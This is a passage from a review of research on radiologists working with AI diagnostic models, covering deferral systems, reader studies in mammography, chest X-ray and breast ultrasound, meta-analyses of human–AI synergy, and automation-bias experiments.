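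Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. This was a harder test than the German one because that period includes interval cancers. CoDoC either accepted the model's decision or sent the case to ordinary double reading. It matched double reading on cancers found, while recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives, but the rise in specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% implies about 20%.

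The team also tested CoDoC on a US population that the mammography model had not been trained on. The model was less accurate there, as IAIA-BL was at Emory, but CoDoC learned from local cases to defer more often where the model was weak. CoDoC still improved on both the model and the single US reader, with 55% fewer human readings.

Deferral did not always help. For tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, Dvijotham and colleagues combined radiologists with five commercial models that read chest X-rays. CoDoC improved specificity for three of the models but gained nothing for the two strongest. The team then let a more flexible version learn from the test cases, which is not a fair test but gives an upper limit on what any rule using the score could achieve. That limit was barely above what the model achieved alone. The radiologists were less accurate than these models, and no rule could use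 the score to find enough cases where the radiologists would have done better.

Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, described the research as "purely theoretical" and said the team was evaluating it further with partners. Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* cites CoDoC and describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2024), in *A Semiautonomous Deep Learning System to Reduce False Positives in Screening Mammography*, evaluated a model that picks out mammograms with nothing suspicious on them.

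### Lesions nobody biopsied and doctors who never saw the score

Biopsy studies leave out the lesions that doctors decided to watch. In Leeds, these included benign-looking lesions in women under 25. A model would presumably flag some of them as suspicious, which would create pressure to biopsy them. Counting only the biopsies a model would have cancelled therefore misses the ones it might add. A clinic could avoid these added biopsies by running the software only after a clinician has decided on a biopsy, but then the software couldn't catch cancers among the lesions that doctors choose to watch.

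The number of biopsies that could be avoided also depends on how readily a clinic does biopsies. Leeds biopsied every solid lesion in women aged 25 or over. A clinic that already follows the 2025 guidance would have fewer benign biopsies to avoid.

The small number of cancers is harder to fix, because cancelling a biopsy makes most sense for lesions that are rarely cancer. The Leeds study had five cancers in its target group, and the Hengyang study had 18 in its test set. Screening studies include hundreds or thousands of cancers, but they test a different decision.

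Clinicians in these studies also had no chance to react to the model. The Leeds clinicians chose between U3 and U4 knowing that both would normally lead to a biopsy. Under the new rule, a U3 rating could mean that a woman has no biopsy. A cautious clinician might then write U4 more often, which would reduce the saving. A clinician who trusts Koios might instead write U3 for a lesion they would once have rated U4, which would weaken the protection that the clinician's rating is supposed to provide. Leibig and colleagues point out that radiologists could correct some of their model's errors, but radiologists could also dismiss correct warnings.

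A clinic that adopted the Leeds rule would also have no biopsy results for the women whose biopsies the rule cancelled. We know that all 87 lesions in the study were benign only because doctors biopsied every one. Sharma and colleagues propose a trial at several hospitals, with scheduled ultrasound follow-up and checks against cancer registries, to find any cancers the rule misses.

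## Reading experiments: does the pair beat either alone?

In the studies on stored cases, clinicians decided without seeing the model's output. In a reader study, several radiologists read the same stored cases with and without a model's output, and their answers don't affect any patient's care. Researchers compare both sets of answers with the best available diagnosis.

### How a reader study works

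A reader study needs many radiologists and many cases, because radiologists vary in skill and cases vary in difficulty. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation*, tested a model called VersaMammo with six radiologists and 500 mammograms. That is a decent number of mammograms, but other radiologists might use the model quite differently from these six.

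If everyone read the cases first without the model and then with it, practice or memory could explain an improvement. Many studies therefore use a crossover design. Three of Huang and colleagues' radiologists began without VersaMammo and three with it, and they swapped a month later, when they had presumably forgotten most of the cases. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* describes a simpler design, in which six radiologists read 258 examinations without software and then, two weeks later, with it. Their median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3, but practice may explain some of the drop.

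Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, recorded the first answers of four junior radiologists in Iran, then immediately showed them the AI's output. This makes it easy to see which answers changed. But the radiologists also got a second look at the images, which might have changed some answers even without the AI.

Researchers usually pick cases so that cancer is far more common than in practice. The Iranian study had 120 cancers among 600 screening cases. At the ordinary rate of about 6 per 1,000, it would have needed 20,000 women to include that many. But some results then no longer apply to a real clinic. If a reader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, 90% of their suspicious calls are correct when half the cases are cancer, but only about 5% are correct at the screening rate. Readers who notice that one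 in five cases is cancer may also become quicker to suspect it.

Finally, the experiment needs a reference standard, which is treated as the right answer. For breast cancer, this is ideally pathology, with a couple of years of follow-up for women who had no biopsy. Many other diseases have no definitive test, so researchers use expert opinion instead.

The choice of cases can also make the task easier than real work. Ahmadinejad and colleagues left out every case that expert radiologists had placed in BI-RADS 3, the category just below the biopsy threshold. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the women for whom the choice between biopsy and waiting is hardest.

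### Better than the radiologist, or better than both

The review *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2022 Korean study in which ten radiologists read 200 mammograms with and without commercial software. The table shows the average AUC.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Five breast radiologists | 0.813 | 0.884 |
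| Five general radiologists | 0.684 | 0.833 |
| Software alone | | 0.915 |

The software helped both groups. The general radiologists' sensitivity rose from 52.1% to 79.4% with almost no change in specificity. Even with its help, neither group scored as high as the software alone, although for the breast radiologists the confidence intervals overlap.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "augmentation" to mean that the pair does better than the human alone, and "synergy" to mean that it does better than either the human or the AI alone. The Korean study found augmentation but not synergy.

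Many studies compare only radiologists using a model with radiologists working alone. That is the right comparison for a hospital where a radiologist must decide anyway, for example by law, but it can't show that a model should advise instead of decide. On the Korean figures, a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to add a radiologist to the software.

*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reaches a similar result with data from a mammography reader study at Radboud University. It models several ways of dividing the decision between the radiologists and Transpara, a commercial program. All of them did better than the radiologists alone, but none did better than Transpara alone. The radiologists' scores and the program's were only moderately correlated (0.45 for cancers and 0.29 for other cases), so each probably had some information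 the other lacked. But Transpara was so much more accurate that the radiologists' extra information couldn't make up for their extra mistakes. The paper also finds that joint strategies can beat both when the two are more evenly matched.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on chest X-rays. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals and the rest from a hospital group in Vietnam. The cases were 324 old X-rays from Stanford's health system. The AI was CheXpert, a model published in 2019 and trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image to give a probability for each possible finding.

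The experiment had a two-by-two design, which means that the researchers varied two things independently.

| | No AI predictions | AI predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and predictions |
| Clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and predictions |

The history contained the referring doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. For each finding, radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought it was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

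The team ran the experiment in three ways. One group of 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each of the four conditions, and saw no case twice. A second group of 33 each read 60 cases in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart. The last 35 each read 50 cases without the predictions and then again with them. Radiologists in the second group moved their estimates towards a prediction on the screen, but not towards one they had seen for the same case in an earlier session, which suggests that two weeks is long enough to forget a prediction.

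Five chest radiologists from Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, set the reference standard. They assessed every case with the history available, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

On the two main findings, CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that the best possible combination of the model's prediction and a radiologist's own estimate would have an AUC of 0.88, so the pair could beat either alone.

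Seeing the model's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the model's by 18.3%, but on average the radiologists' estimates came no closer to the reference standard. Clinical history brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the reference standard, a small gain that shows the radiologists could use information the model didn't have. The predictions also made reading about 4% slower.

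The average combines effects in opposite directions. Confident predictions that a finding was absent improved the radiologists' answers, while uncertain predictions made them worse. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident that nothing was there. The losses are consistent with the radiologists' tendency, described earlier, to ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. The radiologists also gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the correct weight.

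### Who should read which X-ray

Agarwal and colleagues applied the deferral rule described earlier to these results. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10. They estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm was typically half as bad as a missed finding. They did not know what dollar value to put on a missed finding, so they tried a wide range.

If a miss costs less than about $100, the model should decide nearly every case. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take on more cases, but never more than 51%. In most of those cases, the radiologist should work without seeing the model's prediction. Few cases are best left to a radiologist and the model together. The most accurate division of cases made fewer mistakes than having radiologists read everything unassisted, and it saved $4.90 per case in reading time.

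The result would be very different if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly. If a miss cost $10,000, the pair would then decide about four in five cases, and the model alone would decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training or feedback could bring real radiologists closer to that ideal.

Applying this to breast biopsies calls for caution, partly because the reference standard is expert opinion. If the model detected a real finding that the five experts missed, the study counted that as an error. The team got similar results with other standards, such as using only cases where the experts clearly favored one answer. But all of these standards come from radiologists looking at the same images, whereas a biopsy provides independent evidence.

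CheXpert is also an old model. A newer one would probably do better alone, but that wouldn't necessarily help the pair. If radiologists kept making the same mistakes, a more accurate model would mainly give hospitals a reason to let it decide more cases alone.

The biggest difference is the threshold. If a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, a doctor should act once the probability passes one in three. A prediction of 30% is close enough to that threshold that the decision could go either way, and predictions like this made the radiologists worse. In a breast clinic, where the threshold is 2%, a score of 30% means biopsy, and it still does if the radiologist shifts it to 20% or 40%. The decisions that matter there are between roughly 1% and 5%. Agarwal and colleagues grouped all predictions below 20% together and found that they improved the radiologists' answers, but this doesn't show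 what happens around 2%.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same 227 radiologists across 15 findings, but counted right and wrong answers instead of measuring distances between probabilities. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI's predictions and 90.61% with them, so the AI removed about one error in twenty. An earlier analysis of 140 of these radiologists had found that skill didn't consistently predict who would benefit. Martin found a clearer pattern by also considering calibration, here meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matched their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more when calibration was equal, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more when accuracy was equal.

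This makes sense, since radiologists have to know when their own judgement is unreliable to know when to take advice. But a typical difference between radiologists goes with a change of only about half a percentage point, and the calibration result just misses statistical significance when every radiologist counts equally.

### A hundred other experiments

The chest X-ray result might be peculiar to one model or task. Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Only some were medical. Others involved tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and the participants included students and paid online workers.

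They compared such different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. A g of 0.5 means the pair scored half a standard deviation higher than whatever it was compared with.

| Pair compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Better of human and AI, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
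| Better of the two, where the human was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People therefore did much better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. A little of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact. When the two solo scores are close, picking the higher one afterwards tends to select a score raised by luck, which makes the pair look worse by comparison.

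The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that people who are better at a task than the AI are probably also better at knowing when to trust it.

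If the same holds in radiology, synergy will become harder to find as models improve. Mammography software already does better than many radiologists in reader studies, which makes it similar to the hotel-review case. A model that is slightly worse than its users, as IAIA-BL may have been at Duke, is more likely to produce synergy than an excellent one.

Across the experiments, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence significantly changed the pair's performance. This counts against the Duke team's hope that explanations would help radiologists use a model well, although few of the experiments resembled theirs. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the human or the AI in advance. They showed a slight gain (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could be chance.

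The experiments also varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any particular one. Malone thinks it would be wrong to conclude that people should stop working with AI. He thinks researchers should look for better ways to combine the two.

### Whether people could learn to do better

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that the experiments had given people little chance to learn. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reviewed all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants attended one session, had no practice and made 30 decisions without finding out whether they were right. Only 10 papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

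Synergy averaged g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, where synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable they are.

That would favor interpretable models, but there is little evidence for it. Only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback, and their credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may also have differed in other ways. In three experiments with detailed data, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI over time, but only when the cases contained clues about when to trust it.

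Radiologists get less helpful feedback than these participants did, especially about the women they advise to wait. A hospital could provide better feedback by training radiologists on stored cases with known outcomes, half an hour at a time, with the model's output beside each image. Berger and colleagues' results are a reason to try this, and a reader study could test it by giving feedback to only half the readers.

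### VersaMammo: a mammography model that helped experienced readers

In some reader studies, the pair does beat either alone. In Huang and colleagues' study, two junior, two mid-level and two senior radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to mammograms. The AI model VersaMammo showed them boxes and outlines around lesions, its own category and its confidence. The table gives macro-F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of a category's cases that the reader recognised with the share of the reader's calls for that category that were correct, and macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all categories.

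| Readers | Without VersaMammo | With VersaMammo | Difference from VersaMammo alone (52.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior (1–5 years) | 36.5% | 52.5% | −0.4 points |
| Mid-level (6–10 years) | 46.1% | 56.4% | +3.5 points |
| Senior (over 10 years) | 51.1% | 55.0% | +2.0 points |

The junior radiologists improved most with the model's help but did no better than the model alone. The mid-level and senior radiologists did better with the model than either they or the model did alone. Radiologists at every level also read faster with the model, and the juniors took about half as long.

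This goes against the pattern in the meta-analysis, since VersaMammo was more accurate than all three groups and two of them still achieved synergy. But VersaMammo was only slightly more accurate than the senior radiologists, and the Radboud analysis suggests that synergy is most likely when the members of a pair are closely matched. With only two radiologists at each level, an advantage of two or three points could also easily come from the particular people who took part.

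The larger problem is that the reference standard was the BI-RADS category other radiologists had assigned, not whether the woman had cancer. Huang and colleagues had trained VersaMammo on radiologists' BI-RADS categories too, so a reader who followed it could score higher by adopting those radiologists' labelling habits, without recognising any more cancers. The macro-F1 score also treats all mix-ups alike, even though confusing category 3 with 4 changes whether the patient has a biopsy and confusing 1 with 2 makes no difference to her. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can help radiologists agree on categories, but much weaker evidence that a radiologist and a model together make better biopsy decisions.

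### Letting the model have the final word

In nearly all of these experiments, a human sees the AI's opinion and then decides. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments*, also tested the reverse, where the AI receives the human's opinion and then decides. Eleven consultant radiologists from London hospitals each looked at 100 brain scans of patients with tumours and predicted whether an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent, would make part of the tumour light up on a further scan. If it wouldn't, the patient might be spared the injection. The reference standard came from gadolinium scans the patients had actually had.

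Each radiologist gave an answer and a confidence from 1 to 10, then answered again later the same week with the model's prediction on the screen. For the reverse arrangement, a formula adjusted the model's prediction using the radiologist's first answer and confidence, so no new readings were needed. The formula could be set to adjust every prediction or only the uncertain ones. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

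| Arrangement | Who has the final word | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | Radiologist | 0.698 | 0.658–0.739 |
| Radiologist sees the model's prediction | Radiologist | 0.743 | 0.711–0.775 |
| Model alone | Model | 0.824 | 0.774–0.874 |
| Model receives the radiologist's answer | Model | 0.841 | 0.791–0.891 |

Both combinations used a radiologist's opinion and the same model's prediction. The result was 0.743 when the radiologist made the final decision and 0.841 when the formula did. For this task and this model, the software should therefore make the final decision. Radiologists who saw the prediction often kept their own answer when it was worse.

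It is much less certain that the radiologist improves the software's results. Adding the radiologist's answer raised the model's score by only 0.017, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The formula also had an advantage, because Ruffle and colleagues chose its settings using cases with known answers (though not the cases they scored it on). The radiologists had no such chance to learn how much weight to give the model. Their task was also unusual, since radiologists normally look at the contrast scan instead of guessing what it would show.

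The radiologists in the study by Ruffle and colleagues gave an opinion but had no say in what the formula did with it. They could not take over as a pilot can, although the paper compares the arrangement to an autopilot with a human at the controls. In a breast clinic, the same arrangement would make the model a decision-maker. It would also need different settings, because adding the radiologist's answers raised specificity from 72.7% to 77.9% but lowered sensitivity from 92.0% to 91.0%. With the usual mix of cancers and benign lesions at biopsy, that would avoid about nine benign biopsies for each extra missed cancer, far fewer than the 49 that the 2% threshold requires.

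A more modest option is to let the software decide only the cases where the radiologist is in doubt. Ahmadinejad and colleagues tried this in Iran, treating BI-RADS 0 and 3 as doubt. They also tried a rule that took the more severe of the two opinions unless the radiologist considered the breast entirely normal. This second rule raised AUC from 0.830 for the radiologists' first answers to 0.884, sensitivity from 54.8% to 83.9% and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%.

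The rise in specificity is odd, since such a rule can only add suspicious calls. It presumably came from radiologists changing their minds after seeing the output, or from how the study scored doubtful answers. The readers were also inexperienced and missed nearly half the cancers without help, so almost any competent second opinion would have improved their results.

### Breast ultrasound and the biopsy decision

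Ultrasound reader studies come closer to the biopsy decision because the readers judge a lesion that someone has already found. The best-known result is the New York model's 27.8% reduction in biopsy recommendations, mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues report that the AI also had a higher AUC than the radiologists in the reader study, at 0.962 against 0.924. The reduction in biopsies is measured against radiologists alone, so it is evidence that AI helps radiologists (augmentation), but it doesn't show whether the pair also beats the AI alone (synergy).

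More recent results are mixed. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six readers assessed 258 lesions, half of them malignant. With the software, their AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.953, a statistically significant increase. Their sensitivity rose from 94.2% to 96.3% and their specificity from 64.0% to 71.6%, but neither change was significant. The readers ranked the lesions better with the software, but it is unclear whether they also made better yes-or-no decisions.

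If those changes are real, they would be worth having. Suppose that 1,000 lesions are due for biopsy, that 350 of them are cancer, which is close to the US rate, and that only those the readers call suspicious are biopsied. At the 2% threshold, net benefit would be 324.9 for the readers alone, 333.3 for the readers with the software, and 336.7 if every lesion were biopsied. Readers using the software would avoid 465 benign biopsies but miss about 13 cancers, and at this threshold the missed cancers would outweigh the avoided biopsies.

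Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, tested a model trained on images and BI-RADS descriptions of each lesion. Like the Duke team, they want it to support radiologists, not replace them. Both junior and senior readers in a group of eight became more sensitive when they used the model. Higher sensitivity alone doesn't establish that their decisions improved, because readers can achieve it by recommending more biopsies.

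Experienced readers may gain less from AI. In *Evaluation of AI diagnostic systems for breast ultrasound*, the AI was about as accurate as expert breast radiologists and more accurate than junior ones. All the readers' AUCs rose with its help, but not significantly for the most experienced, who had also been the most accurate without it.

Readers can also respond differently to the same advice. *Whole-lesion-aware network based on freehand ultrasound video for breast cancer assessment* reports that AI made radiologists more consistent overall and raised their specificity in difficult cases. But one radiologist moved relatively many lesions into a higher BI-RADS category after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers suggest that this reflects how far that radiologist trusted the AI, or a personal threshold for suspicion, more than a lack of experience. Whether the software leads to more or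 fewer biopsies could therefore depend on the doctor using it.

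## Reading experiments: do radiologists catch the model's mistakes?

The case for a decision aid depends on radiologists overruling the model when it is wrong. An ordinary reader study, with a few hundred cases, includes too few of a good model's mistakes to test this well. Some researchers therefore deliberately show radiologists wrong advice, either by altering a model's output or by picking cases the model got wrong.

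### Planted BI-RADS suggestions

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

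| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy on the 40 later mammograms works out to about 71%, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion. The inexperienced group scored about 62%, so they would have done better by copying. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to biopsies that find no cancer.

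These figures probably overstate the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong without one. A radiologist who chose category 1 instead of 2 also counted as wrong, though neither category leads to a biopsy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured people's reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a product they use every day.

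### Follow-ups in 2026

Two mammography experiments published in 2026 included readings of the same cases without AI. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led the one described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with a model's recommended category, and finally with both the recommendation and a heat map. Without telling the radiologists, the team moved 30% of the recommendations up or down by one category. The radiologists saw half of these altered recommendations before reading the mammogram and the other half after giving a first answer.

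The table shows how often the wrong recommendation swayed them.

| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Radiologist first | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The effect held, though it looks smaller than in 2023. When radiologists saw the AI's output first, without a heat map, the rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced.

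The second experiment used actual mistakes made by a commercial product. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the English screening programme read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with software from the company Lunit. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers chose the cases so that the software missed 14 cancers and flagged 14 healthy women. For the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the software.

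The team also tracked the readers' eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on the missed cancers, fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. This drop is small compared with the large loss of sensitivity, so less searching may be only part of the explanation. A Dutch eye-tracking study, covered in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, found that radiologists with AI were more accurate and looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. Focusing on flagged areas presumably helps radiologists find cancers the model has marked but makes them more likely to miss the others.

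Specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39% when readers used the software, even though it had wrongly flagged every one of them. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. After the software put three prompts on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two readers still marked anything. The low scores may have reassured them. Or the readers may have called back fewer women the second time, which by itself would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The experiment can't rule this out because everyone read without AI first.

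How much this would harm a screening programme depends on how often the software misses a cancer. If it misses one in ten, a 32-point fall in sensitivity on those cancers lowers a reader's overall sensitivity by 3.2 points. The reader still finds more cancers overall if the software raises sensitivity on the other nine-tenths by more than about 3.6 points. These results are therefore compatible with studies in which AI helps on average, but they are strong evidence against the assumption that the radiologist will catch what the model misses.

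### False alarms are easier to reject

Radiologists can also be more sceptical of software than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to be second readers for 220 women, with the first reader's marks visible. The first reader was randomly either a commercial AI system or a radiologist, and in half the cases the second reader didn't know which.

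The odds that the second reader corrected a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Telling second readers that the first opinion was an AI's raised the share of cases they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. The pattern was similar in a Stockholm screening trial, where radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist, according to DOTmed.

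But most of the corrections Sossavi and colleagues observed were of false alarms. Counting AI and human first readers together, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). Among the AI's false alarms, they rejected 63% of those on benign macrocalcifications (coarse specks of calcium) but only 21% of those on benign masses. A benign mass that software has marked as suspicious is a common candidate for biopsy.

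Despite the extra scrutiny, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because the AI's first reads contained more false alarms.

A radiologist can reject a false alarm by examining the marked spot, but has to search the whole image to find a cancer the software missed. At the biopsy stage, someone has already found the lesion, so the model can't cause anyone to overlook it. The danger is that the model underestimates how suspicious a cancer is and the radiologist agrees to wait.

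### Does experience protect?

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues tested this kind of error on 20 trainee radiologists in Turkey. The trainees read 15 invented cases, presented as written reports without images, and chose between biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up and routine screening. Each case included an "AI estimated malignancy risk", which was right for some trainees and wrong for others.

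For the cancers, early-stage trainees chose the right management 92% of the time when the estimate was correct and 48% when it was wrong. Advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly 88% of the time with a correct estimate and 96% with a wrong one, so the wrong estimates did not visibly lower their accuracy.

Experience seems to protect radiologists best against advice that is far off. The wrong estimates were a median of 41 percentage points away from the right ones, and someone who knows what a spiculated mass usually means can see that a low risk figure doesn't fit it. In Milan, where the recommendations were off by a single category, they swayed even the most experienced radiologists in about three cases out of ten.

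Studies in other fields also found that AI tends to influence less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), readers looked at brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. In Aubreville's *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI. In 7% of consultations, they gave up a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seems to have made the errors larger.

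*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from the large chest X-ray experiment described earlier, across 15 findings. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained from the AI's predictions. Inexperienced radiologists have more to lose from wrong advice but also more to gain from correct advice, so whether they benefit overall depends on how often the model errs. Juniors' difficulty resisting wrong advice is therefore not enough reason for hospitals to give AI only to senior radiologists.

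Individual differences are also hard to measure. The paper defines a radiologist's benefit as their average error without AI minus their average error with it. A radiologist whose typical error is 15 points might, by bad luck, average 18 without AI and then 15 with it. They would look like a weak reader whom the AI had helped by 3 points, even though it had made no difference. A hospital that used a few dozen test cases to choose which radiologists should work with AI would often be choosing by luck.

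### Explanations

The Duke team expected that showing radiologists the model's reasons would help them reject bad predictions. Two later studies of ultrasound systems showed explanations to larger groups of readers, but neither can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

The newer system is IBUS, which Zhong and colleagues published in October 2026. Eight radiologists first assessed 300 cases without it. More than two weeks later, they described each lesion in BI-RADS terms, and IBUS used their descriptions and the image to produce three likely BI-RADS grades, a probability of cancer and a heat map. With this help, the radiologists' AUC rose from 0.755 to 0.788. IBUS alone scored 0.849, so the radiologists gained about a third of what they could have gained by copying it.

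They changed 237 of their 2,400 gradings.

| | Moved to a higher grade | Moved to a lower grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 151 | 15 |
| Benign lesions | 47 | 24 |

(The paper also gives 175 for the first figure, but only 151, the sum of its separate counts for junior and senior readers, fits the total.)

Zhong and colleagues report that whenever a reader changed the grade, the reader had judged that the heat map covered a clinically relevant area. They take this as a sign that readers used the model's output selectively and correctly. But 62 of the 237 changes were in the wrong direction, and readers had judged the heat map relevant in those cases too. For benign lesions, readers changed the grade in the wrong direction about twice as often as in the right one. Readers evidently can't tell from a well-placed heat map whether the prediction is right, as the Duke model's results at Emory also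 showed.

IBUS is also vulnerable to errors in the reader's description, which a model working from the image alone would not use. In one cancer that Zhong and colleagues examined, deleting the word "indistinct" from the description lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 74 percentage points. A radiologist who overlooks a blurred margin may therefore get a reassuring score that reflects the same oversight, and mistake it for an independent second opinion.

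The other system is TAILOR-Diag, which Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Knowledge-driven AI-generated data for accurate and interpretable breast ultrasound diagnoses*. It has a general classifier and three specialised ones, for unclear margins, calcium specks and DCIS. The display shows which specialised classifiers contributed to the answer and what each predicted. Nine radiologists assessed the lesions in stages: first from the plain ultrasound images, then with patient details and images of blood flow, and finally with TAILOR-Diag's prediction and the steps behind it.

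Adding information in stages shows the effect of each addition. The patient details and extra images made little difference. The AI stage raised the readers' average specificity by 6.4 percentage points on 227 lesions, with no loss of sensitivity. In the first stage, TAILOR-Diag's own specificity had been 33.5 points above the readers' average at the same sensitivity, so they again gained only a small part of the possible improvement. Two of the nine readers did better with the model than it did alone, and they pointed out an error by following its steps, as the Duke team had hoped readers would. However, all nine readers were co-authors of the paper, and they saw the prediction and its explanation at the same time.

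To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to show some readers the prediction without it. The Milan experiment did this, and heat maps halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong recommendations. But the heat maps always came in the last round, when the radiologists were reading each mammogram for the third time. The raw counts also imply that heat maps cut the odds of following a wrong recommendation by 62%, while the adjusted figure from the team's statistical model is 44%. Finally, the team had planted errors by altering the recommendations. If the heat maps still reflected the model's original output, they might have exposed a planted error in a way they couldn't expose a real one, where the same faulty computation produces both the map and the recommendation.

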